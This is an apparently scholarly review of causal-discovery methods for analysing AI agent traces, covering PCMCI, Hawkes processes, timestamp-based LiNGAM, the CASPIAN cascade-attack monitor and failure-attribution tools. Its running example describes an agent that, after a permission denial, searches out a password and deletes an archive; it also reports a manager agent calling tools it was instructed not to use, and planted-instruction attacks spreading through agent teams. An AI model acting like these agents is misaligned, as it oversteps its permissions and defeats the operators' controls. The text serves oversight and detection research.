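Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, show that conditioning on more variables can make even linear tests miss real links. They used 468 months of climate data, in which Pacific sea temperatures are known to affect air temperatures in British Columbia and not the reverse. Simple correlation suggested an influence in both directions. Conditioning on the whole past of both variables left only the correct one. But when they added an invented variable driven by sea temperature, the test found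 the true link in only 53% of simulated datasets, because the new variable carried some of the same information as sea temperature. Adding six more variables, all irrelevant, reduced this to 40%.

PCMCI first finds a small set of conditions for each variable, then tests each possible arrow using only those conditions. In the invented system of denials (D), searches (S) and archive deletions (U), the true arrows are D → S, S → D and S → U, all with a lag of one. With enough data and a maximum lag of two, PCMCI proceeds as follows on this system.

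1. It lists the possible causes of Uₜ. These are D, S and U at each of the two preceding steps, six in all.
2. It tests each one for an association with Uₜ, with no conditions. Dₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₂ and Uₜ₋₁ have none, so they go. Sₜ₋₁ stays because it is the true cause. Dₜ₋₂ stays because it led to that search, and Uₜ₋₂ stays because it has an earlier search in common with Dₜ₋₂.
3. It tests the weaker candidates again while holding the strongest, Sₜ₋₁, fixed. Dₜ₋₂ and Uₜ₋₂ now add nothing, so they go. If several candidates had survived, the next round would hold the two strongest fixed, and so on.
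4. It repeats this for the other variables, and finds Sₜ₋₁ as the only candidate for Dₜ and Dₜ₋₁ as the only candidate for Sₜ.
5. It tests every possible arrow once more, holding fixed the candidates found for both the effect and the cause. For Sₜ₋₁ → Uₜ, this means holding Dₜ₋₂ fixed, because it is a candidate cause of Sₜ₋₁. The association remains, so the arrow stays.

The result is the correct graph, including the loop between denials and searches.

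The final test gives the method the second half of its name, momentary conditional independence (MCI). For a cause X at lag τ and an effect Y, it is

Xₜ₋τ ⊥ Yₜ | parents of Yₜ (except Xₜ₋τ), parents of Xₜ₋τ

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the parents are the candidates from the first stage. The parents of Yₜ would be enough in theory. The parents of Xₜ₋τ are there because of autocorrelation, the tendency of a variable to stay near its previous value. Two variables that both change slowly can move together by chance for a long time, and an ordinary test will count this as many separate pieces of evidence. Holding the parents of X fixed leaves mainly what was new in X at that step.

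In the climate example, PCMCI found the true link in over 80% of the simulated datasets, even with all the extra variables. In further simulations with 150 time points, tests that conditioned on everything found about 80% of true links among five variables but only 40% among 20. These tests could not run once the possible causes outnumbered the time points. PCMCI kept a high detection rate up to 100 variables. The standard PC algorithm's rate of false arrows was near or below the intended 5% on average, but it reached 25% for some strongly autocorrelated pairs.

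PCMCI assumes that the analyst has recorded every common cause, that no effects cancel out, and that the maximum lag is at least as long as the longest real one. LPCMCI, one of the variants in *Causality for Earth Science* (2024), allows for hidden common causes. PCMCI also assumes stationarity, meaning that the same arrows hold at every step. An agent that can reread its entire history may not have fixed lags.

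Agent traces are also short. Runge and colleagues intend the method for a few hundred time points or more, but the archive trace has five steps, which leaves three usable rows if the maximum lag is two. An analyst would have to pool many episodes, without letting lags cross from one episode into the next. The stationarity assumption must then hold across episodes as well as steps, and differences between tasks become possible common causes.

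### Causes within the same step

PCMCI considers only arrows from earlier steps, which is a problem for agent traces. A step usually includes both an action and its result, so an attempt to open a restricted file (R) and the resulting denial (D) appear in the same row. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, extends the method to such cases. The extension, PCMCI+, has three phases:

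1. It finds candidate causes from earlier steps, much as PCMCI does. Some of them may act only through another variable in the current step.
2. It draws a line between every pair of variables in the same step and keeps the candidate arrows from phase 1. It then tests each connection with the MCI conditions plus various sets of same-step neighbours, and removes those that show no association.
3. It orients the remaining same-step lines with the collider rule and the other rules that PC uses.

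Earlier steps help orient the lines between variables. Suppose agents that have tried a restricted file once are more likely to try another at the next step, so that Rₜ₋₁ → Rₜ. Rₜ₋₁ and Dₜ are associated, but the association disappears when Rₜ is held fixed, so there is no line between them and only the line between Rₜ and Dₜ remains to be oriented. If the arrow ran from Dₜ to Rₜ, then Rₜ would be a collider, and Rₜ₋₁ and Dₜ would be independent when Rₜ was not held fixed. They are associated, so the arrow is Rₜ → Dₜ. Persistence makes the tests harder, but here it also makes the direction identifiable. A static table with only R and D would leave the line unoriented.

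PCMCI+ also avoids a weakness of PC, which tests each connection under many combinations of conditions and deletes it if any one test finds no association. When variables are persistent, some combinations make a real effect look very small. PC then deletes the true arrow, and because it no longer conditions on the true cause, it can add a false arrow from an earlier step. In Runge's simulations with strong autocorrelation and varying numbers of variables, PCMCI+ correctly recovered more than twice as many same-step arrows as the other methods. With little autocorrelation, it performs about as well as PC, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023).

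In October 2026, Runge corrected the stopping rule for the first phase of PCMCI+, which now repeats its last round until there is nothing left to remove. The correction does not affect the simulation results or the proof that PCMCI+ finds the right graph with unlimited data.

### DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM

Two of the static methods also have versions for sequences. Both use the model

xₜ = B₀xₜ + B₁xₜ₋₁ + … + B_K xₜ₋K + eₜ

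where xₜ lists all the variables at step t, B₀ contains the strengths of the same-step arrows, and each other B contains those for one lag.

*DYNOTEARS* (Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues, 2020) extends NOTEARS by estimating all the matrices together. It applies the loop constraint only to B₀, since arrows from earlier steps can't form a loop. It outperformed the other methods in the paper's simulations, especially with many variables. It assumes that one graph holds at all times and in every sequence. As in NOTEARS, its same-step arrows can depend on the units of measurement.

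VAR-LiNGAM predicts each variable from earlier steps only, applies LiNGAM to the prediction errors to orient the same-step arrows, then adjusts the lagged weights to account for those arrows. It needs linear effects and independent, non-Gaussian noise. In Runge's simulations with partly non-Gaussian noise, VAR-LiNGAM recovered more same-step arrows than PCMCI+ when autocorrelation was low, but far fewer when it was high. Like their static versions, both models are better suited to numeric columns, while PCMCI and PCMCI+ can also handle yes-or-no columns.

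Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, applied Granger causality, VAR-LiNGAM and a penalised regression to records of an agent much simpler than a language model. They programmed a video game character to collect a power-up, attack an enemy and then head for the goal, with occasional deviations, and recorded 500 games. The character's behaviour changes once the power-up is gone, which violates stationarity, so they divided the frames into three groups, according to whether the power-up and the enemy still existed, and learned a separate graph for each. An analyst could similarly divide the archive trace into the steps before and after the agent found the password. Dhami and Kersting assumed that the learned graphs were causal in order to demonstrate a way of generating explanations, so the study offers little evidence about the graphs' accuracy.

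### Transfer entropy in teams of agents

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, bring a form of transfer entropy to language-model agents. Their system monitors a team of agents for cascade attacks, in which a planted instruction or corrupted data enters through one agent and spreads to the rest. It follows four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use, and execution data such as delays and errors. For each channel, the influence of agent i on agent j at turn t is

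aᵢⱼ(t) = I(uᵢ(t) ; vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t − 1))

where u is a numerical summary of the source's activity, v is one of the target's, and h is a running average of the target's past. The software estimates how much of v the target's past already explains, and then how strongly the remainder depends on u. This requires no extra calls to a language model and adds less than 1% to the running time.

The influences form a matrix with one row and one column per agent. CASPIAN tracks the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence in the team. It starts an alert when λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ are all rising. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, the sum rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, so the alert starts. CASPIAN then uses further checks to determine whether to declare a cascade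 immediately or wait for more turns.

Two of those checks have no effect as printed. One requires the relative change in the ratio to exceed its absolute change, but the ratio is below 1, so this is true whenever the ratio is rising. The other requires a path through the team whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the links. A single link counts as a path, and the strongest link is always at least as strong as the average, so this check always passes. Removing the second check slightly changes the measured results, so the code probably differs from the printed formulas.

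Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks for building agent teams, which gave 2,908 traces. They report AUROC, the probability that a random attack trace scores higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. In the AutoGen framework, CASPIAN scored 0.942, and the best of 11 other methods scored 0.818. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of benign traces, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks. A language model that read the whole trace afterwards detected 71.3%.

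CASPIAN's reported results on a second framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. The comparison with other methods lists an AUROC of 0.915 and a detection rate of 84.2%, but in the breakdown by attack type, the AUROC is at most 0.894 and the detection rate at most 76.1%. A comparison of language models lists an AUROC of 0.875 for the same setup. CASPIAN still outperforms the other methods on the lower figures, but by a smaller margin.

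Once it detects a cascade, CASPIAN also identifies the agents responsible. Across three frameworks and two benchmarks, it identified the agent where the attack entered in 73% to 86% of cases, the agent that amplified it most in 69% to 81%, and the agent that relayed it to the rest of the team in 65% to 73%. It identified all three correctly in 33% to 51% of cases. Venkatesh and colleagues report no baseline for these scores, so a simple rule, such as choosing the agent that sent the most messages, might do nearly as well.

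Their most useful result for causal discovery is a comparison of ways to measure influence:

| Measure of influence | AUROC | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.748 | 53.4% |
| Mutual information without history | 0.797 | 60.3% |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 | 75.2% |
| Full CASPIAN system | 0.906 | 79.0% |

Taking the target's history into account raised AUROC by about 0.11, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This is good evidence that an analyst should control for what an agent would have done anyway before looking for outside influence. The paper also attributes the gain from replacing cosine similarity with mutual information to "directed, history-aware" modelling, but mutual information is symmetric and that version used no history.

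CASPIAN uses no delay between source and target, so the experiment does not show that delay helps. The appendix on the influence measure defines u and v at the same turn, and only the target's history comes from earlier turns. Transfer entropy requires the source to come before the target. In the example with planted instructions, an instruction affects only the next action, so CASPIAN's formula would give I(Xₜ ; Aₜ | Aₜ₋₁) = 0, while transfer entropy gives 0.147 bits. CASPIAN's score can still register a message and its reply if both fall within one turn, but it does not show which agent influenced the other. That information comes from the log, which records the sender and receiver of each event.

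Venkatesh and colleagues state that they use "causal influence" in an operational sense, to mean that the source helps predict the target beyond what the target's own history predicts. Two agents that react to the same new document could therefore appear to influence each other. This may not matter much for detecting an attack, since a false link can still be a useful warning sign, but someone who uses the matrix to decide which agent to repair could pick the wrong one.

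### Finding the decisive step in a failed trace

Ma and colleagues have a different aim, which is to find the step that decided a failure. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, theirs is the only one of 29 methods for locating failures that belongs under causal discovery. The algorithm, CDC-MAS, has four stages:

1. It describes each step by its technical difficulty, interactions, timing and meaning, and encodes the task and the agents' settings in a context vector.
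2. It runs conditional independence tests, with the context vector held fixed, to find which steps are connected.
3. It orients the connections, using the context vector as a substitute for hidden common causes.
4. It estimates each step's effect on the failure by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along every path to the outcome, adjusting for context and adding up the paths.

The final ranking combines this estimate with the simulated benefit of correcting the step and a measure of confidence. Ma and colleagues state that the algorithm recovers the true graph given unlimited data, but the theorem assumes that the context vector captures all the confounding, which is a strong assumption about a vector learned from the same logs.

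On Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures with human labels, the method found the decisive step in 36.2% of short, automatically generated cases and 18.2% of longer, hand-built ones. The best alternatives, in which GPT-4o read the trace one step at a time, scored 25.5% and 7.0%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 17.1% as the best earlier result, which makes the improvement on short traces look larger than it was. It also says the method did best on every measure, but on short traces the method identified the responsible agent in 48.5% of cases, against 54.3% when GPT-4o read the whole trace at once.

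The sample may be too small to support even the real differences. Ma and colleagues used 80% of the cases for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves about 18 test cases, short and long traces combined. Even if all 18 were short, a score of 36.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 58%, which includes the best alternative's 25.5%. The alternatives also seem to have had a different test set, because their scores for naming the agent in long traces include 55.17%, 51.72% and 34.48%, which are 32, 30 and 20 out of 58.

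A repair experiment gives some independent support. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed traces, had GPT-4o revise the step their method identified as the cause of failure, and ran the task again from there. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes. They did not test repairs based on another method's diagnosis, so the gain shows that the diagnoses were useful but does not show that causal discovery was responsible.

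Performance causal inversion, the paper's principle that causes run in the opposite direction to data, is also mistaken. In the paper's own example, agent A passes incomplete data to agent B and B's analysis fails as a result, so both the data and the causal influence go from A to B. But the formal definition reverses every arrow in the data graph, so that B's failure causes A's. In the archive trace, the deletion at step 4 would become a cause of the search at step 3. Reversed arrows are a sensible way to trace a failure back to its source, but they are not causal arrows. If they were used as causal arrows, an early step would have no path to the outcome for stage 4 to measure. Removing the inversion lowered step accuracy by 8.1 points, so here too the code may not match the definition.

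The ablation study by Ma and colleagues doesn't show how much order contributed to the 36.2%, which is the most important gap in the case for order and delay. They removed the inversion, the context vector, the simulated corrections and a component that measures each agent's importance, one at a time. Removing the context vector had the largest effect, at 13.9 points. But they never removed the temporal stage or shuffled the steps before running it.

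## Learning causes from the timing of events

Step numbers show the order of an agent's steps but not the time between them. In the archive trace, the agent began its search six seconds after the denial and began the deletion 48 seconds after the search ended, but both gaps count as a lag of one step. Step numbers also can't order the steps of two agents working at the same time, because the third step of one may come before or after the seventh step of the other. Clock times preserve the length of each gap and put all the agents' steps on a common timeline.

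An analyst could divide time into equal intervals and apply the methods for sequences to the intervals. Five-second intervals would turn the 387-second archive episode into 78 rows, most of them with no new event, while one-minute intervals would put the disk check, the denial and the start of the search in the same row. *Structural Hawkes Processes for Learning Causal Structure from Discrete-Time Event Sequences* (2023) warns that Granger-type methods miss a link when coarse times make cause and effect look simultaneous. According to *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, estimates of transfer entropy from such intervals can be badly biased, and more data doesn't always bring them closer to the true value. Instead of using intervals, an analyst can model the exact times.

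### Point processes and Hawkes processes

A point process is a random series of event times, such as the moments at which an agent tries to escalate its permissions. Its intensity is the expected number of events per unit of time immediately after time t, given everything that happened before:

λ(t) = lim (Δ → 0) E[number of events between t and t + Δ | history before t] / Δ

If the intensity is 0.002 per second, the chance of an event in the next second is about 0.2%.

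In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the intensity. Alan Hawkes introduced the model in 1971, and seismologists took it up to describe aftershocks, as Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, recount. In the version with several types of event, one type can raise the intensity of another. Suppose an agent makes escalation attempts at a background rate of 0.002 per second, or one every 500 seconds. Each permission denial adds 0.03 per second to that rate, and the addition shrinks by about 10% every second. The intensity of attempts is then

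λ(t) = 0.002 + Σ 0.03 · e^(−0.1(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier denials. The area under each decaying term is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, so a denial triggers 0.3 attempts on average. The number it triggers follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 26% chance of at least one.

| Seconds since a single denial | Attempts per second | Share due to the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0320 | 94% |
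| 10 | 0.0130 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.0035 | 43% |
| 60 | 0.0021 | 4% |

If the model is right, the last column is the probability that the denial triggered an attempt made at that moment. Seismologists use the same calculation to separate aftershocks from independent earthquakes. In a sequence of steps, the lag could be one step whether the attempt came 10 or 60 seconds after the denial.

To fit the model, the analyst looks for the background rate, jump and decay that make the recorded times most probable. Periods without an attempt also count as evidence, though a sequence of steps doesn't record them. For example, 30 seconds without an attempt after a denial is about 25% less probable under this model than under one with the same background rate in which denials have no effect.

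Hawkes models can also include loops. If each attempt led to 0.5 further denials on average, each denial would lead to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 more denials, and a single denial would set off about 0.35 attempts in total. If that product were above 1, denials and attempts would multiply without limit. In the standard model, events can only raise the rates of later events, so modeling a policy reminder that makes attempts rarer requires a nonlinear version.

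The choice of which events to include in the model matters as much as the curve. In the archive trace, the deletion began 91 seconds after the denial, when the denial's direct contribution under these numbers would be almost zero. The denial could still have led to the deletion through the search, which alone took 37 seconds. An analyst who left searches out of the model would probably miss this connection.

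### Local independence

Conditional independence has a counterpart for event times. Didelez (2007), in *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence*, calls one type of event locally independent of another if the other's history adds nothing to the prediction of what happens next, once the analyst knows the remaining histories. For denials (D), searches (S) and archive deletions (U), deletions are locally independent of denials given searches if

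λ_U(t | histories of D, S and U) = λ_U(t | histories of S and U)

This holds if denials lead to deletions only through searches. Knowing when the searches happened is then enough to calculate the current rate of deletions. It applies only to the immediate future, because a denial now can still prompt a search that makes a deletion more likely a minute later.

Unlike ordinary independence, local independence can hold in only one direction. In Didelez's example, from a study of women, the onset of menopause raised the rate of a skin disease, but the disease had no effect on the rate of menopause. The ages at which the two occur are dependent, and a test of ordinary independence can't show the direction of the effect. A graph of local dependences has an arrow from menopause to the disease and none back. Such a graph may also contain loops, such as the one between denials and searches.

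The definition assumes that no two events happen at the same moment, but timestamps rounded to the second will often violate this. It can also mislead when an episode can end early. If a monitor shuts the agent down after a deletion, the rate of every other type of event drops to zero, so they all appear to depend on deletions. Didelez solves this by applying the definition only while the process is still running.

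*Weak equivalence of local independence graphs* (2023) describes local independence as the continuous-time analogue of Granger causality. Hidden common causes, such as an unlogged outage that leads to both denials and escalation attempts, can lead to wrong conclusions with either one. *Model-free Methods for Event History Analysis and Efficient Adjustment* (2025) notes that the observed part of a Hawkes process may not itself be a Hawkes process, which can invalidate a test that relies on a Hawkes model. Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, prove that an analyst can detect unrecorded streams of events and recover the graph under certain conditions on the paths between the streams.

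### Causal discovery from start times

Companies already analyse event logs with process mining, which reconstructs a flowchart of a business process from records of who did what and when. Standard algorithms draw an arrow from one activity to another when the second usually follows the first. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead. In its example, a bank accepts a loan, then emails the customer and archives the file in parallel. Archiving takes longer, so it appears later in the log, and the algorithms draw the chain Accept → Email → Archive. A manager might wrongly conclude that sending the email faster would speed up archiving.

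Their alternative applies LiNGAM to the times themselves. If B starts as soon as A ends, then

start of B = start of A + duration of A

Durations tend to be skewed, with many short values and a few long ones, so they provide the non-Gaussian noise that LiNGAM needs to tell which event is the cause. Suppose B starts when A ends, and that A's start, measured from the beginning of the episode, and A's duration both follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. The best guess for A's start is then half of B's. This guess is off by at most 2 seconds if B started at 4 seconds, but by up to 20 if B started at 40. Because the size of the error depends on when B started, LiNGAM rejects B as the cause.

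Timestamps usually show which activity came first, and Fournier and colleagues test only pairs in their recorded order. The method is therefore more useful for distinguishing a cause from an activity that merely happened earlier than for determining order. In simulated logs of 9,999 loans, LiNGAM correctly found that acceptance caused both the email and the archiving, and that neither of those caused the other. When the email always came before the archiving, both process mining algorithms produced a chain from acceptance to email to archiving.

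However, the published procedure can't produce that result. It runs LiNGAM on one pair of activities at a time and draws no arrow if the errors are independent in both directions. But any delay in the acceptance delays both the email and the archiving. With the paper's uniform distributions, the times of the email and the archiving have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors are dependent in both directions, which the paper says can't happen. A model of all three activities together would give the correct graph, so the code probably uses one.

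The simulations also favour the method when one activity waits for two others. The simulated closing time of a bank application is the sum of the email time, the archiving time and a delay, whereas a real process would wait for the later of the two activities. In one simulation, archiving always finishes last, so under that rule the email would have no effect on the closing time, even if the bank couldn't close the application without it.

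Results on real logs are harder to judge because nobody knows the true graph. In the records of 1,050 hospital patients with symptoms of sepsis, process mining found a chain from registration to basic triage to sepsis triage. LiNGAM found that registration affected the timing of both kinds of triage but found no link between the two. Many patients had a quick basic triage and then a long wait for sepsis triage, probably because of a shortage of doctors, Fournier and colleagues suggest. The finding is plausible and useful, but the log doesn't record a shortage of doctors, so it could also be a hidden common cause, and the method assumes there are none. In a second log, of payment requests, the graph depended on how the analyst measured time. When Fournier and colleagues measured from the preceding activity instead of from the start of the case, the graph no longer had any activity with two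 causes or any cause with two effects.

The method adds little for a single agent that takes one step at a time. Each step starts when the previous one ends, so a delay at any step delays all the later ones. Applied to many episodes like the archive one, LiNGAM would find a chain from the disk check to the deletion. This chain is correct about timing, since a slower disk check would have meant a later deletion. But the company wants to know why the deletion happened at all, and it can't learn that from start times alone.

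### IBM's three-agent calculator

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) applied the method to language-model agents. They built a calculator with one agent to break an expression into operations, one to carry out the operations with tools, and a manager to delegate the work. All three used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed the manager not to call tools itself. They ran the system 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, and recorded a timestamp for each tool call. They then drew two graphs, one by ordinary process mining and one by causal discovery from the timestamps. For the second, they used an extension of the method that combines runs containing different activities (*The WHY in Business Processes*, David, Fournier and colleagues, 2025).

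In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools itself. The graphs also showed calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, because the model sometimes added parentheses to input that had none.

Fournier and colleagues tried to stop the manager from calling tools. They gave it an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. They then rewrote the task and the manager's instructions to forbid tool use more strictly, and after that only the calculator agent called tools. These two changes are better evidence about causes than either graph because they were interventions. The paper doesn't state how many runs followed each change, so the second may have made the behaviour rare without eliminating it.

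The timestamps may have contributed little. Counting each agent's tool calls would have exposed the manager, and the order of calls would have shown where runs diverged. The study did not compare its causal graph with one based on the order of calls alone.

It does offer a useful rule for deciding how many runs to collect. If a branch occurs with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of seeing it at least once, the analyst needs

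(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or n > log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

This means 299 runs for a branch with a probability of 1%, and 2,995 for a 0.1% branch. Only runs that reach the branching point count. Of the 290 runs, only 122 reached the point where, after a division by the calculator agent, either that agent or the manager did the addition. A third option with a probability of 1% would have had a 29% chance of never appearing. If the same share of runs reached that point, finding a 0.1% option there would take about 7,100 runs. Even then, the analyst would expect only about three examples, far too few to learn what causes it.

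### How long a condition must last

Some causes have an effect only if they persist. An agent might tolerate a service that is down for ten seconds but look for a way around it after two minutes. A Hawkes model can't easily represent this kind of duration threshold, because it adds up the contributions of separate events.

Baharisangari, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *A Logic-Based Approach to Causal Discovery*, address this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time windows. Their paper, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, gives the example of a drug that reduces fever only after four consecutive days. In the notation of the logic, the cause is G[0,3] (taking the drug) and the effect is F[4,5] (the fever stops), where G means "always" and F means "eventually" within the window. The method works in four stages:

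1. It divides the recordings into windows of various lengths and keeps those in which two variables are strongly correlated.
2. For each variable and window, it finds a statement that separates desired outcomes from undesired ones, such as "the temperature stays below 101".
3. It turns each statement into a sequence of true and false values, and calculates the transfer entropy between pairs of statements in which the cause's window ends before the effect's begins.
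4. It draws an arrow in the direction with the larger total, and labels it with the pair of statements that scored highest.

On simulated drug data, the method found both the correct direction and the four-day duration. One of three other methods also found the direction, but none could find the duration. On recordings from a car, the method found five of six known links between the accelerator, throttle, engine speed and vehicle speed, compared with three for each of the two best alternatives.

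The evidence about duration is weak. It comes from 18 simulated sequences of 25 time points, with the four-day rule built in, and the method chose the best of many candidate windows without estimating how often chance would produce one as good. For the car, nobody knows the true durations. Transfer entropy can also be positive between two effects of a hidden common cause, and because the method examines only two variables at a time, it can't rule out even a common cause that was recorded. This weakens Baharisangari and colleagues' claim that their method doesn't need to assume that all common causes are in the data, which they base on transfer entropy making no such assumption.

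An evaluator could test the idea on agents more directly by making a service fail for a random length of time in each episode. The evaluator could then find the shortest outage that increases workarounds by experiment.

### Server load, output length and missing start times

The main objection to using timing is that an agent's timestamps depend heavily on things other than its decisions. The 48 seconds before the deletion began could be 2,400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning at 50 per second, or five seconds of reasoning and 43 seconds of failed connections. A language model does no work between calls, and a denial in its prompt is just as visible after ten minutes as after ten seconds, so elapsed time can't affect its next choice unless something in the prompt or the environment has changed.

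This makes the decay in the Hawkes example hard to interpret. If heavy server load halves the speed of every call, the delay between each denial and the attempt it triggers doubles. The fitted decay rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per second, although the agent makes the same decisions. The average of 0.3 attempts per denial doesn't change, so it is more trustworthy than the delay. Load can also be a hidden common cause. A busy server produces both long gaps and timeouts, and if the timeouts lead to workarounds, long gaps will predict workarounds even if longer reasoning has no effect on them.

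In some systems, the software controls when agents act. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that agents in a simulated email network responded far too readily, so it used a Hawkes process to schedule their activity. Fitting a Hawkes model to the resulting log would partly recover that schedule.

The difficulty appears on a large scale in data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) treats regular posting as a sign that an agent is acting alone, and irregular posting as a sign that a human is prompting it. It measures irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as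 autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

Li acknowledges that hosting faults could also make posting irregular, and uses a 44-hour shutdown of the site as a test. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But a shutdown can also create irregularity. An agent that posts every four hours, ten times before a 48-hour gap and ten times after it, scores about 1.6 and would count as human-influenced unless the analyst removes the gap.

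Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found no dominant four-hour rhythm in the site's first week of comments. Li's finding could still hold, since individual agents can keep regular schedules that aren't synchronized. Replies usually came within seconds or not at all, but Eziz warns that scheduled execution, limits on posting or the site's ranking of posts could all produce this pattern.

Logs with a single time per action can also put events in a misleading order. Suppose a second agent had sent a message approving the deletion of the archive, and the message was sent at 09:01:50. The first agent began the deletion at 09:01:40, so the message can't have prompted it. But the deletion finished at 09:02:05, and a log with only completion times would put the approval first. To check whether action A could have influenced action B, the analyst needs to know when A's result became available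 and when the model call that chose B began.

The gaps between tool calls matter for the same reason. Fournier and colleagues, who study business processes, assume that the time between activities is negligible, but an agent's model makes its decisions between tool calls. To address this, they suggest treating the gaps as activities. For agents, that means logging each model call with its start, completion and number of retries, as UK AISI's event format allows, along with the length of the output. The analyst can then compare episodes with similar output lengths and server speeds.

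### Timeouts, deadlines and concurrent agents

Timing is most informative when elapsed time changes what the agent can do or see. If a tool times out after 30 seconds, an operation that takes 29 seconds succeeds and one that takes 31 produces an error, which the agent may then work around. The same applies to expiring passwords and to locks that another program holds temporarily. If the record contains only the order of steps, the error may be the only sign of the time limit, but clock times also show how close other episodes came to it.

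Deadlines can have a similar effect if the agent can see the time. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to repair the nightly report, and each tool result includes the time remaining. At step 4, it might have eight minutes left in one episode and one minute in another, and it may be more likely to skip a permission check in the second. An evaluator can separate the effect of the deadline from that of server load by adding delays of random length to the tool results and comparing how often unsafe actions follow long and short delays.

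When agents run concurrently, clock times may be the only way to establish which events came first, and they can rule out many possible causes without any statistics. They can also help identify the agent that delayed the others, if the analyst models a step that waits for several agents as starting after the slowest one finishes. Clocks on different machines may disagree, and an error of a few seconds can reverse the recorded order of two events. If the error is the same in every episode, LiNGAM can still infer which event caused the other, because a constant error changes only the average delay.

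## Building the graph by reading the trace

Because much of an agent's trace is text, it can show which earlier step led to a later one, unlike most time series, such as temperature records. In the archive episode, the command that deleted the archive contained a password that had appeared in the result of the previous step, a search. That one trace is enough to draw an arrow from the search to the deletion, while the statistical methods would need many episodes to find it.

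The text can also reveal a cause that a comparison would miss. In the preemption example, a second settings file held the same password, so removing the first file would not have saved the archive. But the trace records which file the agent opened, and therefore where the password came from.

The evidence for an arrow from the denial to the search is weaker. After the denial, the agent wrote that it would look for another way, which suggests that the denial prompted the search. But this evidence relies on the agent's own account of its reasons.

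Several recent systems build causal graphs from this kind of evidence, usually by having a language model read the trace. They are designed to explain why agents fail at tasks, and their developers have not tested them on unsafe actions in successful episodes such as the archive episode.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most of these systems use. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the step of the decisive error and a plain-language explanation. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the traces, which have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average 52 steps.

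The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trace τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success, and let τ̃(i, t) be the trace that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The action is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ̃(i, t)) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest is labeled the decisive error. In the archive trace, the agent could have saved the archive by asking for permission instead of searching at step 3, or by refusing to use the password at step 4. Step 3 is therefore the decisive error if the search counts as a mistake.

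The annotators applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. A high score on Who&When therefore means that a method agrees with careful human readers, but it does not prove that correcting the step would have led to success.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a trace. The model read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the error. The highest accuracy any method reached was 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for naming the right step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

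### How CHIEF reads a trace

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present CHIEF, which builds a graph before looking for the error. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 by default, and works in three stages:

1. **Build the graph.** The model divides the trace into subtasks, using two solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the log. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then draws arrows between subtasks, between agents and between steps. An arrow between steps records the output of one step and the matching input of a later one. The other arrows describe how a mistake at one end would show up as a problem at the other.
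2. **Narrow the search.** The model writes a checklist for each subtask, with its goal, preconditions, key evidence and criteria for success. It works backwards from the last subtask and flags those that fail their checklists. It then looks for suspicious agents within the flagged subtasks, and for suspicious steps by those agents.
3. **Separate causes from symptoms.** If a suspicious step had sound inputs, CHIEF blames that step. If it had bad inputs, CHIEF follows the data back to the step that first corrupted them. If the agents were stuck in a loop, it blames the planner for repeating the same instruction, or the agent carrying out the plan if the planner kept trying new approaches. It drops any error that a later step corrected.

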